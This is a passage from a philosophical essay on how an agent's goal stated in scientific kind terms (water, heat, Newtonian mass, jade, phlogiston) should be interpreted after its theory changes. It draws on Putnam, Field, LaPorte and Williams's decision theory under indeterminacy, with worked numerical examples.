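The comparison of 10 with 12 also assumes that each extra litre is worth as much as the last. If the agent's utility were the square root of the number of litres, the liquid would have expected utility 3.2 and the ice 2.2. This reflects how much the agent wants more water when it already has some, and it doesn't undermine the argument, because the same square root applies under both theories.

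### Which kind a sample belongs to

The claim that samples fix reference faces what philosophers call the *qua problem*, after the Latin word for "as". A sample belongs to many kinds. The contents of Putnam's glass are H2O, but they are also a liquid, a drink, a compound of hydrogen and a portion of matter. Someone who points at the glass is in contact with all of these kinds. If contact alone fixed reference, nothing would make "water" refer to one of them rather than another.

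Part of Putnam's answer is that the speaker says, or takes for granted, "this *liquid*". He calls the extra word a marker. The marker narrows what "this" could refer to, but it does so by adding a description that comes from the speaker's head.

His account of "same liquid" has a similar gap. Two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. The important properties usually concern what the stuff is ultimately made of, but Putnam says that importance depends on our interests. In one setting "water" means chemically pure water, and in another it means the stuff in Lake Michigan, impurities included. Normally it matters that water is liquid, but sometimes it doesn't, and we call water vapour, or even a single molecule, "water".

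Suppose the agent in the ice example learns that ice is H2O. By the strict definition, ice still isn't the same liquid as the stuff in the lake, because it isn't a liquid, so the agent has to decide whether it cares about the solid form. Its credence of 0.4 may have combined two doubts. It may have been 0.8 sure that ice is H2O and, supposing that it is, half inclined to count frozen H2O toward its goal, which gives $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Learning that ice is H2O raises the first number to 1, which makes the ice worth $0.5 \times 30 = 15$ litres, but no further experiment on ice will change the second number.

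Externalists usually fill the gap with a claim about what makes two samples the same substance. Nathan Salmon set out the reasoning from the theory of reference to the conclusion that water must be H2O, and Haukioja draws attention to its premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Neither the theory of reference nor the chemist's discovery that the sample is H2O supplies this claim about the nature of substances, and most causal theorists accept that they need something like it.

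Many philosophers of science reject claims of this kind as untrue to how scientists classify things. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that an externalist who gives them up can no longer support the usual verdict about Twin Earth. *Water is not H2O* argues that externalists have often assumed that the kinds ordinary speakers recognize neatly match the kinds chemists recognize. If they don't match, chemists can't discover what ordinary speakers' word "water" covers. Raatikainen, in *Natural Kind Terms Again*, defends Kripke and Putnam. He thinks the critics confuse several questions and make the position look weaker than it is.

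Another way to choose among the kinds appeals to the structure of the world. Christopher Vogel, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2016), quotes the metaphysician Theodore Sider, who holds that some possible meanings "carve nature at the joints" better than others and that this makes them better candidates for being meant. On this view, a word means the candidate that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. This rules out contrived candidates, such as a meaning on which "water" refers to water before next Tuesday and to gin afterwards.

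The argument helps much less with the diamond maker's question about carbon-14. Chemists group atoms by number of protons, which puts carbon-14 with carbon-12, while nuclear physicists also count neutrons and separate the two. Both groupings are natural, and both fit how people used the word "carbon" before they had heard of neutrons.

Vogel would go further. He follows Noam Chomsky in thinking that ordinary words are too flexible for their meanings to determine what they refer to, though he says his arguments only make externalism contentious and don't show it to be false. The milder conclusion is enough here. Contact with samples rules out many things a goal might have been about, but it can still leave several.

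### How people apply words for kinds

Putnam's account depends partly on what speakers intend. He admits that someone could disagree with him about those intentions, since Archimedes might have said that the odd piece of metal was gold because it had certain visible properties and "that's all it takes to be gold". Putnam wasn't certain about ancient Greek, but he thought there could be no serious doubt about English. Experimental philosophers and psychologists have since asked ordinary speakers.

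In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues gave students in the United States and Hong Kong stories modelled on the one about Gödel and Schmidt, and the American students were more likely to answer as Kripke does. The stories were about people's names, so they bear on "water" only indirectly. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020) cites several findings, including work by Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), that hidden structure isn't people's only criterion for membership of a natural kind. It also describes a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, whose participants put the proportion of H2O at 91% in tea and 83% in salt water. Most people would say that salt water is water and tea isn't, so they can't be judging by the proportion of H2O alone.

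Tobia and colleagues then ran their own tests, recruiting 600 people for the first through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story about water, gold or tigers on Twin Earth. In half of the stories, the Twin Earth thing looked and behaved exactly like the familiar one but had a different hidden structure. In the other half, its appearance and behavior differed too. Participants chose one of three statements: the thing is a member of the kind, it isn't, or there is a sense in which it is, but "ultimately" there is a sense in which it isn't truly one at all. The analysis included only the 391 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly. When the thing looked and behaved the same, they answered as follows.

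| Story | In one sense yes, but ultimately not truly | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of those who read about water gave Putnam's answer without qualification. When the thing also looked different, between 69% and 81% said flatly that it wasn't a member, so appearance mattered.

But this table supports Putnam more than the authors suggest. The mixed statement treats hidden structure as decisive, since it says that in a sense the liquid is water but ultimately it isn't. In the water group, 79% chose either this statement or the plain denial that the liquid is water. However, the experiment didn't offer the opposite mixed statement, that in a sense the liquid isn't water but ultimately it is, and some of the people who chose the mixed statement might have preferred that one.

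In a follow-up, 182 people rated two claims separately from 1 to 7, instead of being forced to choose. The claims were that there is a sense in which the thing is a member, and that ultimately there is a sense in which it isn't. For things with the familiar appearance, the average ratings were 4.73 and 4.39, both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues take this as evidence that people have two separate criteria for natural kinds. They allow that people might instead have one criterion and a borderline case, as when someone says that a man of five foot eleven is in a sense tall and in a sense not. That is hard to rule out when the average ratings are so close to the midpoint.

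They also tested whether the setting changes the answer. In an experiment with 456 people, some read that a university's science department had to provide its students with water for practical tests. Others read that a town required approval for making home pools of water. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule than in the science department, and the gold and tiger stories gave the same pattern. The effect was reliable but small. Setting accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings after controlling for whether the story was about water, gold or tigers.

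The same thing happened with a more realistic case, fish with modified genes that people outside the laboratory couldn't tell from salmon. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, nearly all at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, were more inclined to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a science laboratory. The graduate students took longer to answer, so carelessness probably isn't the explanation.

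Tobia and colleagues report that Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) explain such results by two criteria. On their view, a word for a kind has one sense fixed by its causal history and another fixed by description, and people switch easily between the two. Not everyone explains the results this way. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021), report three experiments in which speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. But the speakers' judgements came in degrees, in proportion to how similar a new sample was to familiar, standard ones. Haukioja and colleagues think this is a problem for both externalists and their opponents.

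Either result would damage the argument about goals. If "water" has two senses, someone who wants water may have two candidate goals, and the samples don't determine which one is theirs. If membership comes in degrees, people might judge XYZ to be half-way to being water, but we couldn't infer that they would trade two litres of it for one litre of H2O, since a judgement about similarity doesn't determine a rate of exchange.

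Participants in these experiments decided what to call things, so the results do not directly show what people want. People's goals may follow hidden structure more closely than their words do in some cases and less closely in others. Putnam observes that most people think it important that a gold wedding ring is made of gold and does not just look like it. Someone who is thirsty has no similar reason to refuse XYZ. The real nature of the samples therefore seems to fix what the goal is about for the ring but not for the drink, even though both people may state their goals with words for natural kinds.

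### One referent and two quantities

Even if the samples fix a single referent, the agent may not be able to measure its goal in a single unit, as the history of heat shows.

Kripke argued that the word "heat" refers rigidly to the motion of molecules. Even if it always did, for a long time people who studied heat didn't clearly separate a body's temperature from the quantity of heat needed to warm it. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black drew the distinction firmly in the 1760s. Physicists now measure quantity of heat in units of energy.

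Imagine an agent from before Black's time whose goal is to produce as much heat as possible. It can warm 10 kilograms of iron from 20°C to 100°C, or 10 kilograms of water from 20°C to 40°C. Warming a kilogram of iron by one degree takes about 0.45 kilojoules, and warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2. So

$$\text{iron: } 10 \times 0.45 \times 80 = 360 \text{ kJ} \qquad \text{water: } 10 \times 4.2 \times 20 = 840 \text{ kJ}$$

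The iron ends up much hotter, but the water has taken in more than twice as much heat, so ranking the agent's two options by temperature gives the opposite order from ranking them by heat. The difference is even clearer with ice, which takes in about 330 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts at 0°C without getting any warmer.

Temperature and quantity of heat both measure molecular motion. Temperature depends roughly on the average energy of that motion, while quantity of heat is a total. An agent that learns that heat is molecular motion has learned what its goal was about, but not whether "as much as possible" meant the average or the total. No conversion factor can settle this, because the two measures rank the options differently.

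The argument can fail at this point even though both rival theories are about the same thing. Some physicists once thought heat was a fluid, and others thought it was motion. They could still compare amounts because both sides could measure heat by how much it warmed a given quantity of water. But their common unit came from that way of measuring. An agent with a goal about heat would have had a different common unit if the thermometer had been the only way of measuring that both theories shared.

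Water looks safer because litres, kilograms and numbers of molecules normally rise and fall together. But water expands by about 9% when it freezes, which is why the example was about 30 litres' *worth* of ice. Suppose the traders offer a block of ice that takes up 26 litres and will melt into about 23.8 litres of water. Measured by the space it takes up, the block has an expected amount of $0.4 \times 26 = 10.4$ litres, which is more than the 10 litres of liquid. Measured as meltwater, it has $0.4 \times 23.8 = 9.5$ litres, which is less. The agent may well have a good reason to prefer the second measure, such as wanting the water for drinking, but that reason concerns the agent's purposes, and the agent wouldn't find it by examining the ice.

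Diamond has the same problem. Before isotopes were discovered, counting carbon atoms and weighing them seemed equivalent. They aren't, because a carbon-14 atom weighs about 17% more than a carbon-12 atom. An agent that maximizes the mass of diamond and one that maximizes the number of bonded atoms will sometimes choose differently, yet each could truthfully say that it had always been after the same stuff.

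### What a twin would want

The argument begins from the claim that a goal is about whatever its terms refer to. Suppose somebody moves Oscar1 to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He wakes up thirsty, asks for water, drinks a glass of XYZ and is satisfied, and he never learns of the difference. If his goal was to drink what his word "water" refers to, he failed to achieve it, though many people will feel that he got exactly what he wanted.

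Putnam distinguishes *narrow* psychological states, which don't presuppose that anything exists apart from the person who is in them, from *wide* ones, which may. Jealousy is normally wide, since being jealous of somebody requires that the other person exist. The two Oscars share all their narrow states. If goals are narrow, they therefore share their goals, and both want something like the clear, drinkable liquid found around them. If goals are wide, Oscar1 wants H2O and Oscar2 wants XYZ.

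Decision theory doesn't settle which is right, because the two Oscars would make the same choices in any situation that looked the same to them. Those choices are equally consistent with one shared utility function over clear, drinkable liquids and with two functions over different chemicals.

There are better reasons to think that some goals are wide. Parents who unknowingly took home the wrong baby from a hospital may never notice, but if they found out, most would say they had wanted their own child. The person with the gold ring feels the same way about gold. In such cases, learning the facts would change the agent's mind about whether it got what it wanted, even though nothing about its experience had gone wrong. Oscar1 probably wouldn't change his mind about the drink.

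Putnam himself later treated a related question as partly a matter of purpose. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" with the English word "water". Whether he added a footnote saying that the liquid was XYZ would depend on why he was translating.

The claim that goals follow reference is even more doubtful for the diamond maker. People who use the word "water" collectively intend it to refer to whatever the samples really are. A rule that counts type-6 objects comes with no such intention unless the programmers find a way to build one in. Arbital calls the commonsense switch to counting six-proton nuclei *utility rebinding*, and adds that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. Externalism might explain what the programmers meant by "diamond", but that doesn't make their program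 mean the same thing.

Even an agent whose goal is plainly wide runs into trouble when it calculates. Putnam argues that if water is H2O, it is H2O in every possible world, even though we can conceive of its not being H2O. On this view, someone in 1750 who was unsure whether water was H2O or XYZ was unsure which of the two was necessarily true and which was impossible. Likewise, if ice is H2O, and H2O in any form is water, then ice is water in every possible world. The agent gave a probability of 0.6 to the branch in which ice isn't water, so its calculation needed a value for something that could not have happened.

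This isn't fatal, because people can reason sensibly about impossibilities. Someone can bet £10 that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. Only one answer is possible, but the bettor can still give each digit a probability of one tenth and work out what the bet is worth. That works because the stake is in pounds whichever digit is right. Oscar1, weighing the possibilities of H2O and XYZ in 1750, also needs a unit that stays the same either way. The obvious candidate is an amount of "the liquid in our lakes", since he can apply that description whatever the liquid turns out to be. Oscar2 has the same description in his head.

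## Goals whose terms fit two things or nothing

In Putnam's examples a word refers to one thing, even if people need centuries to find out what it is. The history of science also contains words that seem to fit two things equally well, or that refer to something in some sentences and to nothing in others. An agent whose goal contained such a word could learn all of the new science and still find that no fact settled what it had wanted.

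### Newton's "mass"

In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass stays the same however fast it moves. Einstein's special theory of relativity has no quantity of which both claims are true, but it has two that come close. A body's *rest mass*, $m_0$, doesn't depend on its speed. Its *relativistic mass* is

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light, so it rises as the body speeds up. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity. Newton's momentum law is therefore true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass, while his claim that mass doesn't change with speed is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.

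In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word "mass" referred to. Newton had no reason to distinguish the two quantities, and nothing in his use of the word picks out one of them. It would also be wrong to say that the word referred to nothing, because his claim that it takes more force to accelerate a more massive body would then not be true, and it is true whichever quantity we take him to have meant.

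Field proposes that "mass" *partially denoted* both quantities and fully denoted neither. (Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, notes that "denote" is one of several words philosophers use for relations between a term and what it applies to.) A sentence containing "mass" is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "Mass doesn't change with speed" and the momentum law are each neither true nor false. But joining these two claims with "and" gives a sentence that is false on both readings, so we can still say that Newton's theory was false.

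Some philosophers think Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass all along. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone, and a body's momentum is exactly its rest mass times its velocity if we measure velocity as the distance the body covers per second on a clock that travels with it. But Newton believed in a single time that was the same for everybody, so he didn't choose between this kind of velocity and the ordinary kind, just as he didn't choose between two kinds of mass. The reply seems to move the indeterminacy from "mass" to "velocity".

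### Jade

Joseph LaPorte thinks that this situation is common and that speakers often resolve it by making a decision. In *Natural kinds and conceptual change*, he argues that scientists found the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish" had been vague in the language of earlier speakers, and refined the meanings of its words to make it true, rather than discovering that it was true.

One of LaPorte's examples is jade. For thousands of years Chinese craftsmen carved a mineral now called nephrite. Later they encountered jadeite, which looks much like it but has a different chemical composition. Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review of LaPorte's book, compares the craftsmen to Putnam's visitors to Twin Earth, who should refuse to call XYZ "water". After a period of debate, the Chinese extended their word for jade to the new mineral. LaPorte thinks that refusing to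 do so would not have been a mistake either.

His other examples support the same conclusion. People once used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended the word to blue stones with basically the same structure. But a blue stone with the structure of a ruby is called a sapphire, not a ruby. So a shared microstructure is neither necessary for two samples to fall under one word, as the two jades show, nor sufficient. A second review of the book, *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that the experts "simply decided" the matter of jade, and that such decisions follow no consistent policy. For example, it is still open whether we will call birds a kind of dinosaur.

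A debate that ends in a decision doesn't prove that there was nothing to discover. The people debating may have thought that one side was right, and an externalist can say that they ended up using an old word in a new sense. How much they knew is also unclear. If nobody separated the two minerals chemically until the 1860s, the earlier buyers were more like Putnam's Oscars in 1750 than his space travellers. LaPorte's case is strongest for people who knew about the difference and still had to choose.

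A decision about what a word means also need not settle what someone wants. Suppose an emperor wanted as much jade as possible, and his court then ruled that jadeite was jade. He could accept the ruling and still want only nephrite. If his earlier wish really was indeterminate, he could want only nephrite or want jadeite too without misunderstanding himself, and the ruling would not determine which.

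### Dephlogisticated air

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that a burning body gave off a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can't take up any more of it. Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air that had lost its phlogiston and could therefore absorb a lot more.

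The gas was oxygen, but phlogiston does not exist. The usual argument against it concerns weight. According to Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher says that burning absorbs oxygen and emits no phlogiston. Kitcher grants that the phlogiston theory at first fitted the evidence about as well as its rival did.

Kitcher holds that the reference of Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" varied from one use to another, depending on how the speaker picked out the thing on each occasion. It referred to oxygen when Priestley talked about the gas he had collected and breathed, but to nothing when he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air.

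Critics doubt that anyone can sort the uses this way. Priestley thought that the gas in his jar and air without phlogiston were the same thing, so there may often be no fact about which he meant. Other work supports the idea that at least some of the old terms referred to something. *Reference, natural kinds and elements* reports that chemists could translate "dephlogisticated air" almost exactly into other names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" alone had no translation. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) goes further, arguing that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can count as referring because the theory got part of the world's causal structure right.

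A doctor wants to keep as much dephlogisticated air as possible in a sickroom. Her goal can be read as wanting oxygen or as wanting something that doesn't exist, in which case no outcome contains any of it. If oxygen is free, she can bring in as much as she likes, since this is better on the first reading and no worse on the second. If it costs money she could spend on food for the patients, the readings conflict, because on the second reading the money is wasted.

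### A box of helium

The conflict is easier to study with mass, where both readings refer to something. Suppose an agent that learned its physics from Newton has the goal of increasing the mass in a sealed box, summed over the particles inside. The box contains a tonne of helium. The agent can either add 1 microgram of cold dust (option A) or heat the gas with 270 megajoules, which would warm it by about 87°C (option B).

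Helium atoms move about separately, so the heat only makes them faster. Their rest masses don't change. Their relativistic masses rise by the added energy divided by $c^2$:

$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{8}\ \text{J}}{9 \times 10^{16}\ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2} = 3 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{kg} = 3\ \text{micrograms}$$

| Option | Rest mass added to the particles | Relativistic mass added to the particles | Average with equal weights |
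|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 microgram of cold dust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 270 megajoules of heat | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The phrase "summed over the particles" matters because the rest mass of the box as a whole includes the energy of the atoms moving inside it, so a sensitive enough balance would show the heated box to be 3 micrograms heavier. Newtonians assumed that a thing's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. For the heated gas, that is true of relativistic mass but false of rest mass, which gives some support to the relativistic reading. It doesn't seem enough to decide the matter, since Newtonians assumed just as firmly that mass doesn't change with speed.

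A is better if the goal is about rest mass, and B is better if it is about relativistic mass. With equal weights, B scores higher by 1.5 to 1, and it scores higher with any weight above one third on the relativistic reading. If the weights were credences, the agent could choose B by calculating expected value. But if Field is right, the weight of one half isn't the probability that the goal was about relativistic mass, because the goal wasn't definitely about either quantity. No evidence could raise or lower that weight. The agent might still adopt the average as a policy, but it would be giving itself a new goal, much as the Chinese gave their word a new boundary.

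What the goal does settle is easier to state. If $R$ is the set of candidate readings and $U_r$ is the utility function on reading $r$, then

$$X \text{ is definitely better than } Y \iff U_r(X) > U_r(Y) \text{ for every } r \in R$$

Adding 2 micrograms of dust is definitely better than adding 1. Neither A nor B is definitely better than the other.

### Small improvements

A characteristic sign of such cases is that a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice, as it should if someone is exactly indifferent between the two. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes how a person may have no preference between A and B, prefer a slightly better version A+ to A, and still have no preference between A+ and B. Hare says the attitude can be one of "tortured ambivalence".

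The agent with the box faces a choice with the same structure, but without the torture. If we raise the dust in Option A from 1 microgram to 1.1, or to any amount up to 3, A is still worse than B on the relativistic reading and better on the other. An agent that averaged the two readings with equal weights would switch to A at 1.5 micrograms.

However, insensitivity to small improvements doesn't prove that a goal is indeterminate. Someone torn between two careers may be insensitive in this way, and so may someone who knows too little to assign probabilities. Robert Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that choosing between conflicting values, as in the career case, is itself choosing under indeterminacy. That claim about values is controversial, and the case of "mass" doesn't depend on it.

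Hare's title comes from a puzzle about such preferences. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed crates will deliver Option A and which Option B, and somebody has added 0.01 micrograms of dust to the left crate. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed. If it knew, it would have no definite preference between the crates, whichever way the coin had landed, so it seems to have no reason to prefer the left crate now. But both crates have the same chances of delivering A and B, and the left one has a bit extra, so it seems that the agent should take the left crate.

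An agent with two precise readings should take the left crate, because its expected value is higher on both. It is 0.51 against 0.50 if mass means rest mass, and 2.01 against 2.00 if it means relativistic mass. The puzzle is harder for agents whose preferences don't come from a set of utility functions. *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses Hare's puzzle to motivate an impossibility result, under which no decision theory for such agents can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each look plausible.

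### Choosing when no fact decides

The most detailed account of how to choose in these cases is by Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. He borrows a story from Peter van Inwagen about a machine called the Cabinet. A man, Alpha, goes in, and a man whom we name Omega comes out, so altered that it is indeterminate whether he is Alpha. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers to make Omega rich in return for a small payment, which Alpha could otherwise spend on a party. Williams assigns the following utilities:

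| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject the offer | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet killed people at random half of the time, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and rejecting −40, so Alpha would invest. With real indeterminacy he has the same table but, in Williams's view, no such rule for combining its columns.

Williams gives Alpha a set of pairs of beliefs and desires, one pair for each way of making "Alpha" precise. He calls these ways "sharpenings", and they play the same role as candidate readings of a goal. He starts with a rule that Weatherson named Caprice, which permits an action if and only if it is best on at least one reading. Caprice would allow Alpha to invest always, never, or only when the prize is large enough. Williams thinks Alpha should have no such fixed pattern, so he adds a rule called Randomize. Under this rule,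 the agent picks arbitrarily, and its chance of picking an action equals the proportion of readings on which that action is best. If we count the two readings of "mass" equally, the agent should choose A half the time and B half the time.

These rules forbid compromise. A third option, C, adds 0.9 micrograms of dust and 162 megajoules of heat, which adds another 1.8 micrograms of relativistic mass. In total, C adds 0.9 micrograms of rest mass, slightly less than A, and 2.7 micrograms of relativistic mass, slightly less than B. If the correct reading depended on a hidden fact, an agent that gave each reading a probability of one half would choose C, which adds an expected 1.8 micrograms. Williams's account forbids C because it isn't best on either reading.

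In Williams's own example, a patient may be alive or dead, and a doctor can give an expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If the doctor doesn't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible hedge. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams says the doctor must choose between the expensive treatment and none.

The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out a less severe theory in *Hard Choices* (1986). He denies that an agent with conflicting values always has a single ranking behind them, and he says that a rational act need not be the best one, only "admissible". In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he calls it extremely unrealistic to give agents a single set of numerical utilities, and more realistic to treat them as committed to a set of permissible utility functions. An act is admissible only if it has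 the highest expected utility on some permissible function. Unlike Williams, Levi also counts every weighted average of two permissible functions as permissible. This makes C admissible, since it is the best option for any weight between about 0.06 and 0.75 on relativistic mass. When several options remain, Levi's agent chooses, roughly, the one with the best worst case.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C |
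|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | C |
| Caprice | A or B |
| Randomize | A or B, each with a chance of one half |
| Levi | A, since its worst case is 1 microgram, against 0.9 for C and 0 for B |

Levi's averages make sense for someone who cares about both money and leisure and hasn't decided how much weight to give each. They make much less sense for "mass". The average of rest mass and relativistic mass is a well-defined quantity, but nobody would suggest that Newton was talking about it. So Williams seems right about this case. The candidates are things the word might have referred to, and there is no compromise because no candidate lies between them.

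### Choices in sequence

Caprice can leave the agent worse off when it has to choose more than once. Suppose the agent already has the right to an improved Option A, with 1.1 micrograms of dust. It is offered Option B in exchange, and Caprice permits the trade because B is better on the relativistic reading. It is then offered the original Option A, with 1 microgram, in exchange for B. Caprice permits this too, because A is better than B on the rest-mass reading. The agent ends up with 1 microgram when it could have kept 1.1, which is worse on both readings. If it chooses at random each time, this will happen in a quarter of cases. Williams has a parallel example in which Alpha invests and then accepts half of his money back to cancel the deal.

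Under Williams's remedy, the agent keeps a record of the readings, and once it has done something that is best on only some of them, it rules out the others. After swapping its dust for B, it would rule out the rest-mass reading and so refuse to swap back. A similar discussion about artificial agents appears under *Why Not Subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. There, too, an agent that follows a rule called Caprice can't be represented as maximizing one utility function, and it has to look beyond the present trade to avoid such losses.

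The remedy makes what an agent may do now depend on what it did earlier. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss denies that rationality includes any rules that essentially link different times, objects to Williams's theory, and proposes alternatives. Her general view has some appeal here, because if the agent forgot its first choice, it is hard to see why the second would be irrational. But it would be odd to advise an agent that remembers its first choice to accept a sure loss.

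The philosopher Adam Elga found another difficulty, which is that Caprice can forbid an option that looks obviously right. Suppose the agent can take A, take B, or wait five minutes and make the same choice with an extra 0.01 micrograms of dust. The agent knows that if it waits, it will then choose between A and B at random. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.51 for rest mass, where A now is worth 1, and 2.01 for relativistic mass, where B now is worth 3. Caprice forbids waiting because it isn't best on either reading.

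Williams has two main answers. The first is to evaluate whole plans. "Wait, then choose A" is better than A now on the rest-mass reading, and "wait, then choose B" is better than B now on the relativistic one, so both readings support waiting. The second, which attracts him more, is that choosing is a way of making up one's mind. On each reading, the agent assumes it will act rationally later and so do what is best on that reading. When the time comes, it forms a real but groundless judgement about what its goal is, and sticks to it.

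Neither answer helps an agent that tosses a coin to decide between A and B, even if it gets the same extra dust for doing so. Tossing the coin is forbidden, though it gives exactly the same chances as waiting and then picking arbitrarily. Williams regards this as a striking prediction and sees no argument that it is wrong. He points out that an agent that makes up its own mind will refuse to swap back later, while a coin toss gives it no reason to refuse. It is still hard to believe that an agent does wrong by tossing a coin when it can see no reason to choose either option. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) surveys the alternatives, comparing three kinds of theory about what guidance to give someone when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do.

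### If vagueness is ignorance

Epistemicists deny that such cases exist. On their view, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), even a word like "bald" has a sharp boundary, and we can't know where it is. The number of hairs that separates the bald from the rest depends on how people use the word. Slightly different use would have moved the boundary without our noticing, so a correct guess about a borderline case would be too lucky to count as knowledge.

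The main argument for calling this uncertainty ignorance comes from logic. Take the sentence "Newton's word 'mass' referred to rest mass", and suppose that it is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if and only if the word referred to rest mass, and false if and only if it didn't. So the word neither referred to rest mass nor failed to, which is a contradiction. The sentence must therefore be true or false, and if nobody can find out which, they are ignorant of a fact.

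If epistemicists are right, what looks like indeterminacy in a goal is uncertainty about what the goal refers to. The agent can assign credences to the possible referents and choose between A, B and C by expected utility. In the same way, the patient is either alive or dead, and a doctor who doesn't know which can hedge between the two possibilities.

Opponents can answer the argument from logic without giving up much. They can agree that the word either referred to rest mass or didn't, since this is true on every reading, and deny only that one of the two alternatives must be definitely true, just as Field denies that "mass doesn't change with speed" is either true or false. They must then give up the principle that a sentence is false whenever its negation holds, and Williamson thinks this is too much to give up. Some philosophers keep that principle as well and understand indeterminacy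 in another way, so the dispute about logic doesn't settle the issue by itself.

Another reply is that it is unclear what could make the hidden fact true. Epistemicists can say that meaning depends on use in ways too complicated for us to trace. That may be credible for "bald", where millions of uses might add up to one boundary. It is harder to believe for "mass", which has only two serious candidate meanings. Almost everything Newtonians did with the word fitted both, because they never dealt with anything fast enough for the difference to show.

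Williams adds an argument from how people talk. In a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange in steps too small to see, an epistemicist should think it very unlikely, but not impossible, that the boundary of "red" falls between any two given neighbours. Most people seem to rule it out. We should expect this on Williams's account. If the boundary could go in a hundred places, only one reading in a hundred puts it between a given pair, so someone who picks a reading at random will nearly always flatly deny that it is there. But this is evidence about people's judgements, and an epistemicist can say that people are overconfident.

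Even if the epistemicist is right, the agent wouldn't know what credences to have. Nothing it could observe bears on whether "mass" referred to one quantity or the other, and giving each a probability of one half would only be a guess. If it refuses to guess and uses a range of probabilities, it may choose much as Levi's agent does. It might also wonder why the answer should matter to it. Someone who wants a gold ring has reasons to care what the metal is made of, but here the hidden fact would be about the use of an English word, and it is strange that this should determine whether to heat a box of helium.

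### When readings share a unit

The comparison of 1.5 with 1 made sense only because a microgram was the same on both readings. This came from the physics. At everyday speeds

$$m \approx m_0\left(1 + \frac{v^2}{2c^2}\right)$$

so a one-kilogram object moving at 300 metres per second has a relativistic mass only half a nanogram greater than its rest mass. A kilogram of cold lead is a kilogram on either reading, and so is a kilogram of cold feathers. Physicists could go on using the same standard weights after 1905.

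Thomas Kuhn thought such agreement was easy to overrate. In a passage that John Norton discusses in *Meaning spaces*, Kuhn denies that the laws we get from Einstein's theory at low speeds are Newton's laws, because the words in them still have Einstein's meanings. He may be right about the meanings, but the agent needs only the numbers, and these agree at low speeds. Rivat (2025) takes a more favourable view of old theories in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*. On this view, a term of physics succeeds in referring if we can specify what it refers to within the range where the theory is accurate. This would explain why the word "mass" worked well for two centuries. It doesn't obviously settle which of the two quantities the word referred to, since they are almost indistinguishable within that range.

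The two readings of mass can share a unit and still favor different choices. The atoms in the box move much slower than light, so if the gas started at room temperature, the two readings of its mass after heating differ by only about 13 micrograms in a tonne. But the agent is choosing between changes of a few micrograms, which are smaller than that discrepancy.

The readings of "jade" also share a unit, because a kilogram of nephrite is a kilogram of jade whether or not jadeite counts as jade. In general, one reading may include everything another does, or the readings may agree on every case in which people learned the word.

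A single case where two quantities agree isn't enough to set an exchange rate between them. The agent from before Joseph Black's time, which wanted as much heat as possible, might have meant temperature or quantity of heat. If it set the rate by warming a kilogram of water by one degree, a degree would be worth 4.2 kilojoules. If it used a kilogram of iron, a degree would be worth 0.45 kilojoules, and nothing in the goal makes water a better sample than iron. For mass, any slow object gives the same rate.

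When one reading of a term refers to nothing, there is no sample to start from. The doctor can measure oxygen in litres, but no quantity of it equals a litre of air without phlogiston. If she had to weigh the two readings, she could say how much oxygen a patient's meal was worth if the term means oxygen, but on the other reading she would know only that oxygen was worth nothing.

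## How a goal extends to a theory its owner never considered

The agent that learned its physics from Newton had never considered what it would want in a world like Einstein's. Neither its word "mass" nor the objects it had weighed settled the question. Its goal may still carry over, either because the new theory resembles the old one closely enough or because the agent already had dispositions that cover the new case. If neither is true, the agent has to decide what its goal will be from now on.

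### Matching two models by their structure

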